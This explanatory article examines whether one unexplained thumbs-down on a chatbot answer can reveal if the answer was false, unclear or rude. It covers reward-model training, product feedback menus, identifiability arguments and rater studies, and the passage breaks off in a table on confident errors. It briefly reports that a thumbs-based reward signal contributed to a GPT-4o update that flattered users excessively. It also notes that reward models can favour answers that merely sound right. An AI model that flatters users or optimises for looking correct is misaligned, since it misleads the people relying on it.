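# Separating wrongness from unclarity in a single negative human rating

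## What does a thumbs-down record, and how does it reach training?

Most AI chat systems let people rate an answer, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Companies use these ratings to monitor how a product is doing, and they use some of them in training, which influences what later versions of the system write. Here, a negative rating means a thumbs-down or a low overall score that one person gives to one answer, with no reason attached. It records that the person disliked something about the answer, but not what they disliked. The fix depends on the reason, because a false answer needs different content, while a confusing one needs the same content in clearer words.

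Take a user who asks a chatbot why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. The true explanation is short. Air pressure falls with altitude, so water boils at a lower temperature (about 90 °C at 3,000 metres), and the pasta sits in cooler water. Suppose the user asks three times and gives every answer a thumbs-down:

- The false answer: "Water boils hotter in the mountains, so the pot takes longer to come to the boil." Anyone can follow this, and it is wrong.
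- The jargon answer: "Reduced ambient pressure depresses the saturation temperature, which slows starch gelatinisation." This is correct, but the user has never heard of saturation temperature or gelatinisation.
- The condescending answer: "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta cooks more slowly. Most children could tell you that."

The false answer is wrong, meaning it contains a false claim or a mistaken step. The jargon answer is unclear, meaning this reader cannot follow it even if its content is true. The condescending answer has a tone fault, meaning its manner puts the reader off even if it is true and clear. Unlike wrongness, unclarity and tone faults depend on the reader. A physicist would easily understand the jargon answer, and some users would laugh at the remark about children.

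One answer can have all of these faults. A chatbot might blame the slow cooking on an "elevated saturation temperature" and add that this ought to be obvious, a reply that is false, obscure and rude. The user may have reacted to one fault or to all of them, so the rating may not have a single cause. A thumbs-down can also come from an answer to a different question, a long wait or a slip of the finger.

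In the pasta case, all three clicks record the same rating, which shows only that the user was unhappy. The company's database will usually hold the text of the answers as well, so someone who knows the physics could guess from the false answer why the user disliked it.

### From the thumb to a training signal

During training, a language model produces far more answers than people could rate. Developers therefore use the ratings they have to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people will judge an answer. The reward model typically starts as a copy of a language model, with the part that picks the next word replaced by one that outputs a single number. It takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score, r, which is higher for answers that people are predicted to like more.

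For single ratings, training the reward model is a yes-or-no prediction problem. Write z = 1 for a thumbs-up and z = 0 for a thumbs-down. The sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability p that the answer gets a thumbs-up:

p = sigmoid(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r))

Training then tries to make the following number, the binary classification loss, as small as possible:

loss = −[z · log p + (1 − z) · log(1 − p)]

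For a thumbs-down, the first term is zero and the loss is −log(1 − p). If the reward model initially gives the false answer a score of 0, it predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the score, and at a score of −2 the predicted probability is 0.12 and the loss is 0.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the score is p − z, so how strongly training pushes the score depends on the current score and the rating. The arithmetic is the same for the jargon answer and the condescending answer, because the rating enters the formula only through z, which is 0 for all three.

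What the reward model predicts still depends on the texts. Over many thousands of ratings, it learns whatever features go along with thumbs-downs. These could be falsehoods, long words or sneers, in whatever mixture the data contain, and the result may be a model that favours answers that merely sound right. Even a good reward model predicts only how people react on average. It may correctly predict that people tend to dislike condescension, but that doesn't settle why one user disliked one answer about pasta. Evidence about average reactions is often used as if it bore directly on individual ratings.

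Developers more often train on comparisons. A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt is better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback, describes training on such relative judgements as common practice, with scores for single answers often serving as side information. The standard formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who proposed it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

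P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

This is the same as giving each answer a strength of e^r and making A's chance of winning equal to its share of the combined strength. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, A should win 73% of the time, and if their scores are equal, 50%. When the rater prefers A, the loss is −log sigmoid(r_A − r_B), which training reduces by raising r_A relative to r_B. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score learned this way is meaningful only relative to other answers' scores.

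A comparison carries somewhat more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the user noticed the error in the false answer and still preferred the condescending one, they probably cared more about truth than manners here. But real answers usually differ in several ways, and the preference doesn't show which difference decided the choice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be incorrect. The strength of the preference can also be lost, as when some early developers had raters use an eight-point scale and then reduced the ratings to a binary signal for the reward model.

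Users normally see one answer at a time, so a thumbs-down from everyday use doesn't compare that answer with another. If several answers to the same prompt have been rated, a developer can pair the best-rated one with a lower-rated one. Other methods work with unpaired labels. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, for example, trains the language model itself on up-or-down labels. These choices change how the rating enters the training calculation, but none of them recovers a reason the user didn't give.

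Once there is a reward model, developers can use it for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In its usual form the algorithm maximises the average of

r − β · D

where D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point and β sets how heavily that drift counts. The penalty is there because a model that chases the score without restraint tends to find odd answers that score well and that people dislike.

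Each answer still gets one number. If the false answer and the jargon answer both score −2, the reward term penalizes them equally. The score doesn't indicate that the physics in the jargon answer is correct, and a language model could avoid the low score by changing the explanation, the vocabulary or both.

### What products ask for

The obvious way to learn why a user gave a thumbs-down is to ask, and many products do. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 products with generative AI features as of March 2025. It found feedback tools in 32 of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The most common design was a pair of thumbs, often followed by a menu of reasons, a text box or both. Every menu listed some problems with output quality, such as relevance, accuracy or tone. Some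 forms required a reason or a comment, while others accepted the vote alone. Some menus allowed only one reason, so a user who found an answer both false and unclear had to leave out one of those complaints.

The team then built its own feedback form, with eight optional reasons, and watched 13 eBay users try to use it to report an imagined problem. Most were unsure whether they could pick several reasons, or wrongly assumed they could not. Checkboxes made this option clearer than rounded buttons, though several people remained unsure. A single ticked reason is therefore weak evidence that the rater saw only one fault.

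Users also disagreed about whether the thumb rated the text the system had just produced or the feature as a whole. In the second case, a thumbs-down under the pasta answer might mean that the user was tired of the chatbot in general. Some people also found the wording of the reasons unclear. Some of the 24 eBay staff who assessed existing products found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart. Several of the test users thought "Not what I was looking for" was too vague to be worth ticking, since a thumbs-down already meant that.

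A study of thirteen people from one company's customer panel cannot show how common these misunderstandings are, and the participants were acting out scenarios rather than reporting their own problems. Still, the misunderstandings arose on a form that its designers built to avoid the faults of existing forms. Making the reasons compulsory might not help. Frik and colleagues advise against it because users who feel obliged to explain may close the form without voting, and they consider a vote without a reason better than no vote.

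The help pages for the big consumer chatbots show only part of the feedback menus. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to report a conversation to tap the thumbs-down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern". Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* explains that users can choose a reason after clicking "Bad response", and gives "Offensive / Unsafe" as the example. Gemini users with school accounts or certain work accounts cannot enter additional feedback.

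For business products the complete lists are public, in the technical documentation. Amazon Q Business is a workplace assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and AWS's *MessageUsefulnessFeedback* sets out the record that it keeps of each rating. The time and a verdict of useful or not useful are compulsory. A comment of up to 1,000 characters is optional, and so is the reason, of which the record holds just one. The available complaints are:

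- not factually correct
- not complete
- not concise
- not helpful
- not based on documents
- incorrect or missing sources
- harmful or unsafe
- other

The false pasta answer has a label that fits it exactly. For the jargon answer, the user would have to choose "not helpful" or "other", and the condescending answer would probably get one of the same two labels. So even a conscientious user could use this menu to separate wrongness from other faults, but would need to write a comment to separate unclarity from a tone fault.

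Google sells a comparable service, Discovery Engine, for building search and chat tools over a company's own data. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, last updated in June 2026, lists reasons for feedback that include an inaccurate response, an irrelevant one, an offensive or unsafe one, poor formatting and bad citations. Another reason, "incomprehensive", could mean that the reader did not understand the response or that the response left something out, and the official definition only repeats the word. According to the documentation, each record must include a positive or negative verdict, while the comment and the reasons are optional. A record can include several reasons, which is an advantage over the Amazon format.

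The documentation page has its own thumbs for rating the documentation, and their menu lists "Hard to understand" separately from "Incorrect information or sample code". Offering a distinction between unclarity and wrongness is evidently not difficult, but menus divide complaints differently. *Give feedback on responses*, the help page for the AI assistant of a small vendor, MobileAction, describes a menu that has an entry for "Style or tone" but combines incorrect and incomplete answers in one entry, and allows only one choice.

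### What companies do with the ratings

A user who presses the thumb usually sends the company the conversation as well as the rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out of training can still send feedback, and the company may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*, which covers its commercial products, likewise allows training on chats that users submit through the thumbs. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback. Removing that link protects the user, but it presumably also makes it harder to check whether the same person often complains about jargon, which would help in interpreting a thumbs-down that has no comment.

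Trained reviewers look at feedback on Gemini, and Google uses the data to develop its products and "machine-learning technologies". For Discovery Engine, Google Cloud mentions only logging and metrics. A thumbs-down therefore may not reach a reward model. Lambert says that some applications use preferences from users to train future models while others use them only to compare existing ones, and that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Permission to train on a conversation also doesn't show whether the rating was used as a label, as a filter or to prompt a human review.

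Thumbs ratings are publicly known to have reached training in at least one case. According to Frik and colleagues, OpenAI reported in 2025 that an added reward signal, based partly on users' thumbs ratings, had contributed to a GPT-4o update that flattered people excessively.

### Why users seldom say more

A written complaint could give reasons that the menu leaves out, and later experiments give some idea of how useful such reasons are, but few people write them. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset drawn from about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which under 4% contained feedback in the user's own messages. Some of that feedback was as short as "wrong".

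The researchers interviewed 16 chatbot users for half an hour each to find out what holds people back. Eleven used chatbots for demanding work such as coding and research, and five mostly for everyday questions. They grouped the obstacles into common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness.

Common ground breaks down when the chatbot loses track of what the user wanted. Participants often responded by starting a new chat or doing the job themselves, without writing down the complaint. Verifiability is about how much work it takes to check the output. One participant described reading the output as "more of a gut check", and a reader who checks this way may never find out that the pasta answer is false, let alone report it.

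The communication barrier is the most relevant to unclarity. One participant said "Explaining why is hard", and another knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. The jargon answer makes this worse, because someone who cannot follow an explanation will struggle to say where it went wrong. The informativeness barrier is simply that people write too little. One participant admitted that "out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it". Several of the less experienced users had not known they could give feedback.

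Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a better interface would help. They built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It adds tools for commenting on particular passages, comparing versions and clarifying a vague complaint by answering questions about it. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT, in random order. The researchers then coded every message in which a participant criticised or steered the output.

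With FeedbackGPT, people said specifically what to change in 91% of messages, up from 66%, and referred to the goal of the task in 58%, up from 32%. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. The share of clearly worded messages rose from 78% to 85%, but that difference could easily be chance in a group this small (p = 0.46). Highlighting a passage seems to have helped people show where the problem was, which makes faults easier to diagnose, but there is no good evidence that it helped them describe the problem more clearly.

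It also took effort, and nine of the twenty felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They were volunteers, mostly recruited through technology companies and universities, who had at least twenty minutes to spend on a draft and an obvious use for a better one. Someone waiting for pasta to cook has much less reason to explain what was wrong with an answer, and can just ask again.

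## Can the cause be worked out from the rating alone?

Ratings alone can't reveal their causes, however many there are, because different mixtures of faults can produce the same ratings. A small model with invented numbers shows how this happens and which extra facts would help.

The model is a noisy-OR, a common way to describe several causes that can each bring about the same effect. Here the causes are the three faults and the effect is a thumbs-down. Each fault in an answer has its own chance of triggering a thumbs-down, whatever other faults the answer has, and the user holds back only if no fault triggers one. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, give the general formula, which for a thumbs-down becomes

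P(down) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × …

with one trigger probability v for each fault that the answer has. The leak, λ, covers causes outside the model, such as a slip of the finger. To keep the arithmetic short, set it to zero for now.

In World 1, 10% of answers are false, and a falsehood triggers a thumbs-down with probability 0.6, since some users don't notice it. Another 20% are unclear, with a trigger probability of 0.4, and 10% have a tone fault, with a trigger probability of 0.3. The faults occur independently, so some answers have more than one. A falsehood is present and triggers a thumbs-down in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of answers, which leaves 94% that escape on that count. The corresponding figures for unclarity and tone are 92% and 97%, so

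P(down) = 1 − 0.94 × 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.161

Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that an answer with a thumbs-down is false. A false answer escapes only if the falsehood fails to trigger (0.4) and the other two faults do too:

P(down | false) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.92 × 0.97 ≈ 0.643

P(false | down) = 0.1 × 0.643 / 0.161 ≈ 0.40

The same steps give a probability of 0.56 for unclarity and 0.24 for a tone fault. The three probabilities add up to more than 1 because faults can occur together. In World 1, unclarity is the best single guess for the fault behind a thumbs-down.

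World 2 swaps the figures for the first two faults. Now 20% of answers are false, with a trigger probability of 0.4, and 10% are unclear, with a trigger probability of 0.6. The factors 0.94 and 0.92 change places, their product stays the same, and the thumbs-down rate is again 16.1%. But P(false | down) is now 0.56 and P(unclear | down) is 0.40, so falsehood is the company's better guess. If the company sees only ratings, it can't find out which world it is in, however many it collects. In statistical terms, the cause is not identifiable, because another explanation fits the observations equally well. The model has six unknown numbers, and the ratings give only the thumbs-down rate.

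### What one fault reveals about another

Suppose the company is in World 1, knows all six numbers, and then learns something about one particular answer. If a reader confirms that the answer was clear, unclarity can't have caused the thumbs-down, and the other faults become more likely:

P(false | down, clear) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.97) / (1 − 0.94 × 0.97) ≈ 0.69

If the reader reports that the answer was unclear, the chance that it was also false falls from 0.40 to about 0.17. Statisticians call this explaining away, because the unclarity already accounts for the thumbs-down and there is less reason to suspect a falsehood as well. The chance stays above the original 0.10 because unclarity triggers a thumbs-down only 40% of the time, so a falsehood may still have contributed. People adjust their guesses in this way, but Cruz and colleagues note that they tend to adjust by less than the probabilities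 require.

Because of explaining away, checking for one fault tells us something about the others, but how much it tells us depends heavily on the model's assumptions. One assumption is the leak, the chance of a thumbs-down when none of the modelled faults is present. With no leak, a clear and polite answer that got a thumbs-down must be false. With a 5% leak, the probability that it is false drops to 58%.

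Whether the causes are independent matters even more. Cruz and colleagues point out that if the causes are correlated strongly enough, learning that one is present can raise the probability of the other instead of lowering it. For example, a chatbot might write badly mainly when it doesn't know the answer, so that 9% of its answers are both false and unclear, 1% are only false and 1% are only unclear. With the same trigger probabilities and tone faults as in World 1, an answer that gets a thumbs-down then has a 71% chance of being false, and learning that it was also unclear raises that chance to 94%.

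### Comparisons leave the same gap

A pairwise preference depends on the difference between two total scores. Suppose an answer that is both false and unclear scores 2 points below one that is true and clear. The falsehood may account for 1.5 of those points and the unclarity for 0.5, or the reverse, and either split predicts the same choice.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, analysed a formal version of this problem for agents that act over many steps and earn a reward at each. Even if a rater reported the exact total reward for every complete run, those totals would not determine how the reward was divided between steps. Raising the reward for reaching a halfway point and lowering the reward for leaving it by the same amount would not change any run's total (ignoring the discount that such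 models apply to later rewards). Comparisons between complete runs don't determine the division either. Comparisons between fragments of runs, including single steps, do determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and raters who make errors exactly as the model assumes.

This is only an analogy for a thumbs-down, because steps in time are not qualities of an answer. Still, it suggests that anyone who wants to know about separate qualities should ask the rater about each one. Skalse and colleagues also show that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. A developer who only wants to pick the better of two existing answers may therefore never need to know whether the worse one was wrong or unclear, but someone who has to repair an answer does need to know.

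It is also unknown how carefully raters look. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing A over B as a default leaning plus attention times the difference in reward. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. That could mean A is better by 1 point and raters have full attention and no default leaning, or that A is better by 2 points and they have half the attention. It could also mean that B is better by 1 point and raters have full attention but a default leaning of 2 towards A. The paper proves that for any candidate rewards and any attention levels, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind therefore can't determine which explanation is correct.

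Asking raters different questions can recover some of the information that pairwise choices leave out. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't show whether people's liking for different options rises and falls together, and argues for asking people to pick the best of three. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats an answer's quality as a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and shows that preferences alone can't determine both. Adding two yes-or-no labels, for whether the answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, does determine both, because the two probabilities give two equations for the two unknowns. These labels still describe overall quality, so the company would learn more about how much people dislike the jargon answer about pasta, but not that jargon was the problem.

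### Estimating what raters penalise on average

The two worlds can be told apart once someone measures the faults. Suppose checkers label a large sample of answers as false or not and unclear or not, and the company calculates the thumbs-down rate for each combination. Tone faults are not measured and occur equally often in every combination.

| Answer | Thumbs-down rate, World 1 | Thumbs-down rate, World 2 |
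|---|---|---|
| Neither false nor unclear | 3% | 3% |
| False only | 61% | 42% |
| Unclear only | 42% | 61% |
| Both false and unclear | 77% | 77% |

The middle rows show how heavily raters penalise each fault, and the labels show how common each fault is. This assumes the labels are reliable, which is doubtful if a checker's judgement of one fault affects their judgement of the other.

It also needs answers that have only one of the two faults. If the faults always occurred together, both middle rows would be empty, leaving only rows that are identical in the two worlds. If they only tend to occur together, the middle rows fill slowly. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²). A developer therefore needs about 1.6 times as many answers for the same precision when the correlation is 0.6, and more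 than five times as many when it is 0.9.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured what this does to a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores AI answers on several qualities, and generated preferences with their own rule, which gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters. The reward model saw the texts and the preferences but not the two scores. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data, then tested the model on new answers with the same correlation and on answers where the correlation was negative.

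On the familiar kind of data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% as the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9. On the shifted data, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would score 50%. So a reward model can perform normally on a standard test while being badly wrong about what drives the preferences. The correlation between these two qualities across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, and accuracy on the shifted data had already fallen to 59.7% at a training correlation of 0.6. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the problem to a shortage of informative examples, since the weights would still be identifiable with unlimited data and an imperfect correlation.

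Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also worry about who does the rating, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and may like them that way. In ratings from everyday use, jargon could then look harmless or even popular, because the people who see most of it can understand it. A novice given the same answer might not. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts and answers to raters at random where possible, and deliberately varying the qualities of answers, which also breaks up the correlations.

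### Doing without fault labels

One substitute for expensive labels is to collect more signals per answer. Halpern and Sontag (2013), in *Unsupervised Learning of Noisy-Or Bayesian Networks*, studied a medical model with 570 diseases and 4,075 symptoms and showed how to learn almost all of its probabilities from symptoms alone, without knowing who had which disease. Their method looks for three symptoms that share a single disease, with no other disease linked to more than one of them.

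Three symptoms can work where two can't because they supply as many independent frequencies as there are unknowns. With one hidden yes-or-no cause and three symptoms, there are seven unknowns: how common the cause is, and how often each symptom appears with and without it. The eight possible combinations of symptoms supply seven independent frequencies. With two symptoms, there are five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

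A thumbs-down is one symptom. A company could add others, such as whether the user rephrased the question or gave up, but unclarity and falsehood would probably affect these in similar ways, which would break the condition. The method also requires knowing in advance which causes can affect which symptoms.

A learning algorithm might also be able to discover wrongness and unclarity as separate dimensions of the answers' text, without any labels. Machine-learning researchers call this unsupervised disentanglement and have mostly studied it with images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that it is impossible without assumptions about both the data and the model.

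Suppose a text depends on two independent numbers, one for wrongness and one for unclarity, that follow identical bell curves. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent, follow the same bell curves, and can generate exactly the same texts. Yet changing either the sum or the difference alone changes both faults, and the texts give no evidence for preferring the original pair. The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels.

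Ratings add some information that those image datasets lacked, so the theorem doesn't rule out every method for rated answers. But any method that separates the faults must rely on added information or assumptions, and later work found that it may not need much. *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) reports that very few labels can be enough, even when they are imprecise. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello, Poole and colleagues used pairs of images that differ in only some respects. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it is enough to know how many factors changed within a pair, without knowing which. Pairs of drafts that share most of their qualities might work the same way for text, though somebody would still have to identify which of the recovered factors was wrongness.

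Recent theorems about reward models do not guarantee that wrongness can be separated from unclarity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) shows that a model can isolate the features that truly affect the reward if the training data come from several settings that differ only in irrelevant features. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gets a similar result from differences between raters, provided that every rater cares about all the legitimate features and no irrelevant feature influences every rater. Both results recover the relevant features as a block but do not determine how they are mixed within it. Wrongness and unclarity are both good reasons to dislike an answer, so they would belong to the same block.

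### Reviews that come with text

The closest thing to a success at splitting an overall rating comes from work on hotel reviews. In *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis on Review Text Data*, Wang, Lu and Zhai (2010) tried to use a review's text and overall star rating to infer how the reviewer rated each aspect of the hotel and how much each aspect mattered to them.

The method first sorts sentences by aspect, starting from a few seed words such as "price" for value or "dirty" for cleanliness and adding words that often occur with them. It then assumes that each aspect's rating is a weighted sum of the words used about it, and that the overall rating is a weighted average of the aspect ratings:

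overall ≈ α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ

where s is the rating of an aspect and α is its importance to that reviewer. The overall rating can't fix these on its own. Three stars could mean a four-star room and two-star service that matter equally, or a five-star room and two-star service with service counting double. The model narrows the choice by assuming that a word carries the same sentiment for every reviewer and that the reviewers' weights cluster around a common average.

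Wang and colleagues collected 235,793 TripAdvisor reviews whose writers had also rated seven aspects directly, so the inferred aspect ratings could be checked against true ones. Only 780 reviews discussed all seven aspects, so for the main test the researchers merged each hotel's reviews, which gave 1,850 long composite reviews. The inferred aspect ratings had an average correlation of 0.46 with the true ones. The correlation was 0.29 for a model trained on the overall rating as if it were the rating of every aspect, and 0.56 for one trained on the true aspect ratings. However, the inferred ratings had a larger average squared error than those from a simpler earlier method. The importance weights had no true values to compare with, though some look sensible. For example, cleanliness had the largest weight in one-star ratings of cheap hotels.

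So text can largely replace labels, at least for averages over many reviewers. A follow-up by Wang, Lu and Zhai, *Latent Aspect Rating Analysis without Aspect Keyword Supervision*, aimed to remove the need for seed words. But hotel reviewers write down their opinions, whereas the text stored with a thumbs-down is the chatbot's answer, which corresponds to the hotel rather than the review. The method would need users' comments to work for chatbots, and few users write any.

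### Diagnosing one rating

A company that knows exactly how much raters penalise each fault on average still may not know why one user gave one thumbs-down. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, explain the difference with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that the cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had done so in the individual case. The court was willing to consider the general claim for the highest dose, but found that the two women whose cases it examined closely had not established that the drug caused their diabetes.

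Dawid and Musio also separate two questions about an individual. Backcasting means working out whether a possible cause was present, in this case whether the answer was false, given the thumbs-down. The 0.40 in World 1 is a backcasting result, and a company that keeps the text can improve on it by checking the facts. Attribution means working out whether the thumbs-down happened because the answer was false. The company may know that the answer was false and that the user disliked it, and still not know whether the error caused the dislike. It would have to know what the same user would have done with a true answer, which nobody observed.

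Average rates put limits on the probability of causation, which is the chance that the thumbs-down would not have happened without the fault. Suppose a company randomly shows users either a plain answer or a jargon-filled one, and 20% of users give the plain answer a thumbs-down, compared with 30% for the jargon-filled one. For a typical user who gave the jargon-filled answer a thumbs-down, the formula in Dawid and Musio puts the probability that the jargon caused it between 1 − 20/30, or one third, and 100%.

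Both extremes fit the experiment. Perhaps 20 users in every hundred dislike both versions and another 10 dislike only the one with jargon, so the jargon was decisive for 10 of the 30 who disliked that version. Or perhaps 30 dislike only the jargon version and a different 20 dislike only the plain one, so the jargon was decisive for all 30. The noisy-OR model implies the first pattern, because it assumes that a fault can never prevent a thumbs-down. That assumption is questionable for jargon, because some experts prefer it.

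Knowing more about the user can narrow the range. If the rates among beginners were 10% and 60%, the lower limit for a beginner would be 83%. The result is still a probability, and it holds only if the beginner is like the others in the experiment.

Some ratings don't have a single cause. Without the rude remark, the pasta answer that blames an "elevated saturation temperature" has two faults, being false and being unclear. With the World 1 trigger probabilities, 47% of its thumbs-downs come from the falsehood alone, 21% from the unclarity alone, and 32% from both at once. Users in that last group would still have given a thumbs-down if either fault alone had been fixed.

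## Can raters themselves tell a false answer from a badly presented one?

The last section's two worlds could be told apart once human checkers had labelled the faults in each answer. Those labels are useful only if the checkers notice an error and judge it separately from anything else they like or dislike about the answer. Experiments from 2023 onwards suggest that ordinary raters often do neither, although people who take the time to check do considerably better.

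### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gathered 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors, bad grammar, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers left "ease of understanding" off the list of errors because they considered it too subjective, so the study covers several faults of presentation but not unclarity itself.

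They then used the marked errors to predict the overall scores:

score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here e is 1 if raters marked that type of error and 0 if they didn't, and w is the number of points the error takes off the score. The researchers estimated the weights with Lasso, a form of regression that adds a small penalty, α, for every unit of weight. An error type whose weight doesn't improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty gets a weight of exactly zero.

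Six of the ten types kept some weight. Refusal had the most, and factual errors and inconsistency (misreporting what the request said) had much less. The four with no weight each occurred in under 1% of the texts.

The penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. In the standard form of Lasso, if the error types are uncorrelated, the penalty reduces the weight of an error that occurs in a share p of the texts by α / (p(1 − p)). Hosking and colleagues set α to 0.01, so an error found in 1% of texts would lose a full point of weight on a five-point scale. The zeros therefore don't show that raters tolerate harmful or ungrammatical text. But the penalty can't explain why factual errors ranked below refusals. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in about 6% of texts and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty reduced the weight of factual errors by roughly 0.2 points and that of refusals by roughly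 0.5, and refusals still ranked higher.

Raters may have forgiven the factual errors or missed them. Different people gave the scores and marked the errors, so one group could easily have missed a mistake that the other caught. Among the error types, crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94). Factual errors take more work to find than refusals, which anyone can see at a glance.

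Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared factual errors with errors of presentation more directly, by planting both in answers. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. The versions covered six kinds of answer, each at lengths of about 50 and 100 words. One kind was fully correct. Some contained false statements, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, and others were true but had the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Raters picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, and Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a higher number means more wins.

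| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd hardly distinguished long answers full of serious errors from true ones in broken English, and preferred both to a short correct answer. The experts, 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, rated the true answers in broken English well above the false ones. Their ratings imply that an ungrammatical true answer would score about 78% against a false one, counting a tie as half a win. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs, so their ratings are rougher, but a rating gap of over 200 points is large. They took about two minutes per comparison. Crowdworkers had to wait at least 20 seconds before answering, but it is unclear how much longer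 they took.

Wu and Aji also asked crowdworkers to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, but this barely helped them distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. On accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and short correct ones scored 963. Caring about qualities other than accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain why the crowdworkers failed to mark down wrong answers.

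### A true answer under the wrong question

Suppose someone asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, and the chatbot replies that tyres lose pressure in cold weather because the air inside them contracts. The reply is true but useless because it doesn't answer the question. Hosking and colleagues used mismatches of this kind as an attention check, by showing raters a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored the mismatched text below the other one in the pair over 97% of the time.

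The error marks were less reassuring, because raters marked the mismatched texts as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often than other texts. They also marked them, correctly, as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. But changing the prompt can't make a text contradict itself, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request and to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality.

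Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly formed a poor opinion of the text and then expected to find errors in it. Psychologists have studied this since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920 and call it the halo effect: a rater's overall impression affects their judgement of each separate quality. But these raters marked no more repetition, refusals or formatting faults than usual, all of which a reader can see on the page. They seem to have relied on their general impression where checking was hard, so judgements of whether an answer is wrong are especially prone to the effect.

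Even a modest halo would distort the estimates in the last section. Suppose the checkers in World 1 catch every false answer but also label a fifth of the true, unclear answers as false. True, unclear answers make up 18% of the total, and false, unclear ones make up 2%. The group labelled both false and unclear would then contain more true answers (3.6% of the total) than false ones (2%), and its thumbs-down rate would fall from 77% to about 54%.

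### Confident mistakes

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the manner of the text on purpose. They added hidden instructions that told the models to write assertively or hesitantly, or in complex or simple language, and collected 1,500 texts. Separate groups of crowdworkers again gave overall scores and marked errors, and a third group rated how assertive and how complex each text was. Because the instructions might change how many mistakes the models made, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the shares of texts with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

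| Style requested | Marked by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

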